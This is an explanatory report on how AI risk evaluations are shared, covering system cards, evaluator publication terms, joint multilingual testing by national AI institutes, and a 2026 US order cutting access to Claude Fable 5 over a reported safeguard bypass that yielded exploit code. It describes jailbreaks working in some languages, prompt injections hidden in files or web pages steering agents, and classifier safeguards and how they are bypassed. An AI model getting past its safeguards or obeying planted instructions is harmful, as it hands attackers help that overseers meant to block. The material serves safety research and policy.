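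Separate publications can be more dangerous in combination. A reader can look up models' virology scores on one website and their failure rates on another, and within minutes find the capable but poorly safeguarded model that most worries the Forum, though neither publisher would have named it. Sharing results privately with the developer some weeks before publication, as software researchers do, would reduce this risk without keeping the results secret permanently.

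### What system cards disclose

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the list of corrections in *System Card* (2026), the company used the Virology Capabilities Test in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, and two days after publication it added a credit to the Center for AI Safety for contributing to that evaluation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had an outside report, from SecureBio, which published all its benchmark scores and a full description of its method on its own website. This is considerably easier to check than a developer's one-paragraph summary of an outside tester's findings. SecureBio could also explain that it had tested several versions of the model, and that the main one was the version it had been told would represent the release. If OpenAI had changed the model afterwards, readers would still know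 which version the scores described.

The September card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A biological score therefore means little unless the card states which of the two was tested. A low score for Fable could come entirely from its safeguards, and would not show how much help someone could get after bypassing them. A score for Mythos more closely reflects the underlying model's ability. Readers need both scores because the difference between them measures how much the company relies on its safeguards.

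An older card shows how much a developer can safely disclose about an uplift study. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with the model's help. The plans scored 25 per cent on average without the model and 63 per cent with it, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic also published a margin of 13 percentage points on either side of each average, so readers could work out that the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6 at the extremes of both ranges. None of this revealed how to make a weapon, so a developer that publishes only the ratio has some reason other than preventing misuse for withholding the margins.

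Readers can use these figures to see what the company measured and to notice some kinds of mistake, but not to confirm that a model is safe. For whatever the figures don't show, they have to trust someone who has seen the private evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let more outsiders see that evidence.

### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would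 carry trade secrets to competitors. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. The company gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff.

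OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, have described their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week project. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which cover a team of six for four months.

| Agreement | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can tell readers |
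|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic, earlier terms | Any part of the review, or all of it | METR reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Non-public information, but not the whole report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether important findings depended on it |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
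| Apollo and OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |

The earlier terms show why the right to describe a restriction matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft. Without that statement, a reader who learned of the veto could reasonably have doubted every favourable sentence. But an evaluator whose report is vetoed cannot publish an explanation, so readers see only the cases in which the company behaved well. The new terms remove that problem for METR because Anthropic can no longer block publication, as Boero (2026) reported in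 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic can still remove the supporting evidence. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The subject was not biology, but the assessment was the first substantial test of the new terms. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the purpose of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

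Anthropic's reason is hard to classify, because a company would hide this information whether it wanted to stay ahead or sincerely believed that faster progress by its competitors was dangerous. Even the company's staff might struggle to separate the two motives. The same ambiguity would arise in biology if a developer withheld the elicitation method that revealed a dangerous ability, since the method might help an attacker and also help a competitor build a better scientific assistant.

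METR's access to private material corrected one impression left by Anthropic's public risk report in August, which had described the speed-up from AI as large but short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers could not have reached that view from the public report. A biological assessment that reports "probably not" as "no" would mislead in the same way, and only someone with the private version would notice.

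OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is more restrictive than redaction. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them, so Transluce will not be able to tell the public what it finds in them. OpenAI will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can compare them with the public version. This is a real check, though the foundation is connected with the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the project as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and Transluce says that its access is not comparable.

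Delay has a clearer purpose than redaction, at least for some findings. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to the summary in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The November agreements also let the company request a delay. For a safeguard bypass, this is ordinary coordinated disclosure. But a finding that a model has more virology knowledge than the company had stated does not need to be held back for a repair in the same way. The company may need a few days to check the finding for errors or remove hazardous details, but a longer delay mainly gives it time to release the model first.

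The new agreements benefit biological testing less than testing in other subjects. The four OpenAI projects concern whether models behave as their developers intend and whether monitoring would catch them if they did not. Anthropic names SecureBio among its evaluators, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. This is partly justified, because a report on biological misuse is more likely to contain hazardous information. But a biological evaluator could safely have the same right as METR to state that a redaction changed its conclusions, since such a statement reveals no biological information.

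Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement because nobody can develop safety standards if the evidence stays hidden. Her subject is the risk of losing control of AI, where methods are unsettled and experts read the same evidence differently. Her objection is weaker for a biological test with a fixed answer key, because two qualified people marking the same answers should mostly agree. It applies fully to the next step, which is deciding how much a score of 54 per cent raises the risk of an attack.

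Companies could make commercial secrecy easier to recognise by labelling each redaction as a hazard, a trade secret or a security matter. An evaluator who had read the original could then object to a wrong label without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic gave METR one general reason for its redactions, so readers cannot tell which of these categories each one belongs to. Labels would work best if someone with no commercial interest also checked them. A government testing institute might do that if developers let it see the unredacted report.

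## Joint testing by national AI institutes: what sharing adds

Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have used a shared network to compare how they test AI models. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They originally called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement.

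Members have run three joint exercises, which are the most direct evidence of what sharing adds to coverage in AI. None involved biological weapons, so they show the benefits of sharing in subjects where a leak would do little harm.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of three tests | School maths, reading comprehension, performance across languages |
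| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Safeguards against requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, and against bypasses |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models | 9, for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking ability |

### Three scores for one model

In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. The American and Singaporean teams also used the same eight worked examples. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 per cent in Britain's and 96.4 per cent in America's.

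The teams then exchanged their code and the model's answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the differences came from how each team's software extracted the final answer and from limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. The teams had found the disagreement by comparing headline results, but they needed each other's code and records to explain it.

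A second team in Singapore could have found the same error, so the benefit came from repeating the test independently, not from working across a border. But few institutes have the resources to run every test twice, and a foreign partner gives them a second team.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British team gave it basic instructions and got 73.3 points out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining the instructions, and got 82.7. If the subject had been virology, a nine-point gap could have put the same model above a danger threshold in one team's test and below it in another's. Two governments that exchanged only their scores could therefore disagree about whether a model was safe to release, even if neither had made a mistake.

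The American team ran the third test and found that the model did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the team had written its worked examples in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages fairly.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the February 2025 exercise as a check on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Every member except the United States is listed as a participant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the method and results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili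 and Telugu. A separate language model marked the answers, and then people fluent in each language marked them too.

On average, the human markers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but none by more than about 10 to 15 per cent. On privacy, however, the safest non-English language beat English by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other.

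Safeguard bypasses produced the worst results. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. South Korea's institute compared the same bypass attempts in Korean and English and found 127 cases in which the model's answers really differed. In 98 of these the bypass worked only in Korean, and in 29 it worked only in English. If language made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

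(98 − 29) ÷ √127 ≈ 6.1.

The 127 cases are not fully independent, because both models received the same prompts. But even if each case had a duplicate among the 127, the distance would still be more than four standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A team that tested only in English would have missed all 98.

The automated grader also made mistakes that only a speaker of the language could notice. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi", which means "Sorry, I can't", but the grader recorded that the model had not refused. Across all languages, its most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

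| Language | Share of answers on which grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

In the other four languages, the grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 5 per cent or less. For Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the safety gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a developer who relied on the grader alone could have ranked the languages wrongly. The human marks are not exact either. South Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed strongly, and a reviewer might change their mind on a second reading.

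Local law mattered as well as language. One prompt tested whether the model would help someone break copyright by copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, pointed out that the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. The prompt therefore no longer tested anything harmful in Canada.

A rich country with many immigrants could do some of this work alone. Canada, for example, provided the speakers of both Cantonese and Farsi. But such a country would have more trouble testing for harms it had never encountered, because a translated prompt can only test for a fraud that its original author thought of. For the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

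Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which scores belong to which model. This spares the developers some embarrassment, but anyone can download both models and the prompts, so a competent attacker could repeat the test and find the weaker model.

### Agents, and faults in the tests themselves

The third exercise took place in July 2025, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). It covered agents, AI systems that plan and use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all with simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file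 or web page, or the request was so vague that the agent could easily leak something by accident.

The better of the two models passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other passed 23 per cent. These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused or bungled a harmless task. In English, agents made execution errors on about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

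Canada's institute found that both models had lower pass rates in Farsi than in English overall, but higher pass rates in Farsi when the user was innocent, even if someone had planted a malicious instruction. The agents often could not operate their tools in Farsi, so the institute concluded that they were simply worse at following the attacker's instructions. A tester who saw only the scores would probably have credited the safeguards. The institute predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so this accidental protection may already be gone.

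Automated graders did worse at grading agents than conversations. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers, so testers cannot correct the scores in every language by the same amount.

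For the hacking tests, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU varied one setting at a time, read the records of what the agents did, and found many faults in the tests. A keyword search suggested that problems such as missing files or failed connections had occurred in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look weaker than it is, which in a misuse evaluation is more dangerous than making it look stronger.

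In the report's detailed results, Model E got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers and Model F did not, but the summary reverses the two. Readers can catch this mistake because the institutes published their analysis as well as their conclusions.

The United States is again not listed among the participants, but the teams used its institute's published version of one of the hacking tests, so testing software can spread useful methods even when a government does not take part.

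### The 2026 best-practice document

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* explains how to choose an existing automated test, run it, and look for errors. Much of the advice would have prevented problems in the joint exercises. For example, it tells evaluators to read the records of failed attempts and to check automated graders against human judgement.

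It advises evaluators to keep three separate sets of questions for elicitation: a handful for exploring, about 70 to 80 per cent for refining their instructions to the model, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. If they refine the instructions on the scoring questions, the instructions may suit only those questions and the score will be too high. It also advises them to record every setting they tried and whether the model's safeguards were on. This advice is safe to publish because it describes how to search for a good method without revealing any that brings out a dangerous ability.

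The document does not cover safeguard testing, red-teaming, agents, specialist assessments or uplift studies. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The network says it left these subjects out because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and that it may cover them later. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention next. But the omitted subjects include most of the work whose findings are hard to share, so the guidance does not yet help an institute decide whether to send a partner a working bypass.

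The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists what to share and what to withhold among the questions on which the network's members had not reached consensus. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July, recommends openness by default, with exceptions for hazardous test questions, insights from attacks on models, and questions that might end up in training data. It would let evaluators send bypass methods securely to the model's developer or to government institutions such as the network's members. This would warn other governments sooner than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers would, but the proposal does not specify how many of the ten members should receive a bypass or who would decide.

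### Thurnherr's three groups

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to make these decisions. It is written for the British and American institutes because the leading AI companies are in their countries. An institute would ask whether a leak could advance dangerous abilities or threaten national security, and whether the information is commercially sensitive. If both answers are no, it shares the information with the whole network. If either answer is clearly yes, it does not, though it may still tell a single trusted ally. Uncertain cases need individual judgement.

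| Group | Thurnherr's name for it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | "No Brainers" | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on how to run an institute |
| Judge case by case | "Gray Area" | Detailed evaluation methods, results for released models, early research, risk forecasts |
| Trusted partners only | "High Trust" | Results and model access before release, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, model files |

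Detailed elicitation methods belong to the middle group because both the benefit and the risk are large. An institute that receives them can run a test it could not have designed, and the reading scores from the pilot show how far results can differ without them. But if the methods leak, an attacker can use them to bring out the same dangerous ability that worried the testers. The methods may also have commercial value. Telling a model to think step by step improves its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A method a government develops for a safety test could similarly help a competitor of the company that let it test the model.

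Thurnherr accepts that her categories are broad and that later work should divide them. Elicitation seems a good one to divide first. Institutes could share general techniques and the hours of effort, which the Frontier Model Forum would let developers publish, with every member. They could share the exact instructions that raised a model's score on questions about pathogens only with partners that will run the same test. They would then need to decide case by case only about the methods in between, such as a retraining method that works for many subjects.

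She also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" in which every institute uses the same methods and misses the same things. In the pilot, if all three teams had used Singapore's original code, they would probably have agreed on a score that was six points too low. Institutes may therefore get better coverage if each tries its own methods before they compare them.

The scheme leaves most decisions to the two countries with the most to keep secret. Other members can bargain with their language skills and local knowledge, as Indonesia used its influenza samples to bargain for vaccines. Sharing only with a trusted ally is also unreliable, as became clear in 2026 when the US asked for models to be withheld from British testers.

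### What rival states can share

China develops some of the world's most capable models, but it is not a member of the network. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider what it and the United States could safely work on together. They identify four risks:

- Joint safety research could make AI in general more capable, including in harmful ways.
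- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They then apply these to four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about the other side's hardware, or someone builds in a secret way to fake compliance |
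| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Shared tests and ways of running them | A partner uses elicitation methods to improve its models, or learns secrets about weapons or cyberattacks |

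Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. An agreed protocol mostly records what both sides already know, whereas a rival can learn what to aim for from a good test of a dangerous ability. For joint evaluations, they suggest choosing subjects that involve no secrets, such as false or biased answers, and point out that testing in many languages would benefit particularly from worldwide cooperation.

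By that standard, China could have joined the February 2025 exercise at little risk. The prompts were public and covered subjects such as tax evasion and plagiarism, and the models were open-weight. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests and Canada ran the Cantonese ones, but no institute took part from China, where most speakers of both languages live. Testers there would have known more about how people in China phrase harmful requests and which requests are illegal. The main argument against inviting them is that regular contact could draw members into sharing more than they intended. Using public tests and openly available software would limit that risk, because everyone would know in advance what would be shared.

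Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safeguards are harder to share safely, because knowing how a filter works can help people get past it.

American and Chinese scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Both governments also took part, with the EU and others, in an international report on AI safety whose interim version appeared in May 2024. That report reviewed existing research, so nobody had to reveal an unpublished test.

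### The talks of 2026

By the summer of 2026, Americans and Chinese had been holding unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) mentions cyberattacks and biological risks among the two sides' shared concerns. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of official talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the governments agreed to continue these talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. AI was also a subject of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

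Officials from the two countries had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, though some news reports called the September meeting the first. That earlier effort led to an agreement in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An alert system would notify a government that something had gone wrong, but would not provide the test questions or elicitation methods needed to look for the same fault in its own models. It is, however, one of the easiest things to share. It requires a common definition of an incident, which Thurnherr would share by default and which Bucknall and colleagues count among the protocols.

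Each side's motives also make the other cautious. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who value the talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same argument and decide to reveal less. Joint testing is difficult even without this suspicion. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, came close to an agreement earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not reach one.

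It is also unclear who would do the testing on the Chinese side. One candidate is a think tank under China's industry ministry. The think tank has published voluntary safety commitments signed by several leading Chinese developers. But the ministry receives reports of software flaws under China's 2021 rules, so foreign institutes might hesitate to send the think tank details of a bypass.

### Chinese open-weight models

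Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is courting other countries with open-source AI while it talks to the United States. China's strong open-weight models weaken the case for excluding Chinese testers, though not for every kind of finding.

The network can still test these models despite the exclusion, because any member can download them without asking. But only the developer can build a better safeguard into the next version. If the network finds that a Chinese model gives harmful help in Kiswahili and doesn't tell its developer, the next version will probably have the same fault, and people in Kenya may use it. The network gains very little by withholding the finding, because anyone who has the model's files can look for the fault.

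Keeping elicitation methods secret also achieves less against China than it would against a country without AI companies. Developers of advanced models have to be good at drawing out what their models can do, and they would probably work out most general methods themselves. The answer key to hazardous test questions, however, could help a weapons programme whatever models the country has, so the network has good reason to share these questions with only a few trusted partners.

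Chinese testers could give the network more time to prepare, because they may be able to examine a model before its release, while everyone else first sees it when attackers do. Thurnherr puts pre-release results in her most restricted group because they can reveal trade secrets and national advantages, so a full exchange with China is unlikely. A short warning would still be enough for some purposes. If the proposed alert system also covered open-weight models that had crossed an agreed danger threshold in testing, the alert would need only the headline result and the planned release date. Other countries could use the weeks before release to strengthen defences outside the model, such as the screening of DNA orders.

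## Fable 5 and the UK institute: access closed at the border in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from both, fearing that hostile actors could get past the safeguards. In September it asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Each restriction lasted only a few weeks, but both times the government used nationality to decide who could have a model.

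### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order, an export control directive, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The directive required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

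The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Anthropic had to comply before it could argue, whereas Fouchier could apply for a permit before sending out his H5N1 manuscript when the Dutch government applied export rules to it in 2012.

In public, officials gave only general reasons and did not identify a particular finding. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security and the possibility that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

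On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, it attributed the report to researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) also traces the order to Amazon's research. An Amazon spokesperson told Ma only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. The Commerce Department did not immediately reply to him.

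According to Bove, Politico reported that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If that request came before the order, the order was less sudden than Anthropic's statement suggested.

### The dispute over severity

The reported bypass was a narrow way to get cybersecurity help. Anthropic said that Fable had identified software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When the company tested weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

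If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable did not deny them the help described in the report, because a hacker abroad could get it from another American model or a Chinese one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read Amazon's paper, said on X that the paper did not describe a jailbreak and that defenders needed these abilities. Her opinion is useful because few outsiders had seen the evidence, but Anthropic chose to show it to her.

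Anthropic's descriptions of the bypass are not entirely consistent. On 12 June it wrote of a demonstration involving a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it mentioned the code but still called the behaviour routine defensive work. In early July it published a list of what Fable's safeguards should stop. The list included exploit development, in a category of work with legitimate uses but a high potential for harm. The bypass therefore seems to have produced at least one thing the safeguards were meant to block, even if weaker models would have produced it too.

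The government also had reason to worry about more than this one report. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. If someone could get past Fable's safeguards in a small way within three days of its release, someone else might soon find a universal bypass, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Showing that the first bypass was harmless could not rule this out.

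But they had some evidence that it was not imminent. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, and nobody had reported one by 30 June. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, later found that Fable's safeguards held while testers broke those of two rival models for under $300 each. That comparison was made in late July, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards, so it supports the decision to restore access better than it supports the original release.

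Anthropic and the administration were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what the bypass added to the tools attackers already had, while the administration's public explanation concerned what attackers might do with the model if its safeguards failed. Anthropic said that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which bypasses to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

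### The repair and who got access back

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, small AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering when a request or reply looks dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past a classifier usually gets only harmless help. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and maintained that all the bypasses reported by the end of June had stayed within it or gone only slightly beyond it.

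To fix the reported bypass, the company trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Repeated attempts raise the odds of a bypass, as they do in Gray Swan's tests. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, twenty tries would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success.

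Anthropic said the few replies that still get through are too vague to help an attacker. If so, retrying would gain little. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not publish the rate, so nobody outside the company can compare the harm prevented with the work disrupted. Many users had already complained that Fable refused too much. Some of the people it now refuses are programmers trying to make their own software safer, and delays to their patches leave their users exposed for longer.

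Americans got access back first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July after a 19-day absence. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

During those weeks, attackers could not look for a more serious bypass in Fable. That was a benefit, though its size depends on whether they would have found one. Foreign defenders lost a coding assistant and, if they belonged to Glasswing, a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for testers in allied governments. The British testers who had helped examine the safeguards before launch could not use the model to check the repair, and neither could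 Anthropic's foreign staff. An exemption for people working on the fault, like the one Wassenaar Arrangement members adopted for software flaws in 2017, would have kept both groups involved without reopening the model to the public.

The order may also affect what people report in future. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Ma that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government and might keep more models to themselves. Companies could also become less willing to report a bypass they find in a competitor's or partner's model. If reporting a narrow fault can take a product away from millions of people, that may deter well-meaning testers but not hostile competitors.

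### A proposed scale for rating bypasses

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026) reported on the first draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The draft scale covers only hacking and has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels, from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer adds up points on four criteria.

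| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The bypass gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

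If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The scorer might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or an attacker could combine the bypass with others.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with the Log4j flaw that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanning program now detects the flaw.

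By this standard, the June bypass would probably have been a CJS-0, because Anthropic found that other models could do everything in the report. Anthropic proposed the scale while defending itself against the government's decision, and the scale gives the most weight to the criterion on which the company's case was strongest. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, since Lewis and colleagues also measure an information hazard by what it adds to widely available knowledge. But Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to this reasoning also applies here. If every developer excuses a bypass because a competitor's model gives the same help, all the models can become more dangerous while their bypasses keep scoring zero.

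The fourth criterion, discoverability, makes severity depend partly on disclosure. A bypass scores zero on it while one trusted tester keeps it secret, and gets the full score once somebody posts it online. This seems right, and it gives testing institutes a way to express the risk of sharing. Before sending a working bypass to nine foreign partners, an institute could score it once as a secret and once as if it had leaked. If the severity level barely changes, the institute can share the bypass fairly freely. If the level would rise from low to high, the institute should send it only to those who can help with a repair.

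Someone still has to assign the scores. A developer has an interest in a low score, and a tester who wants recognition may prefer a high one. A government would also need to decide in advance which score justifies an order like the one in June.

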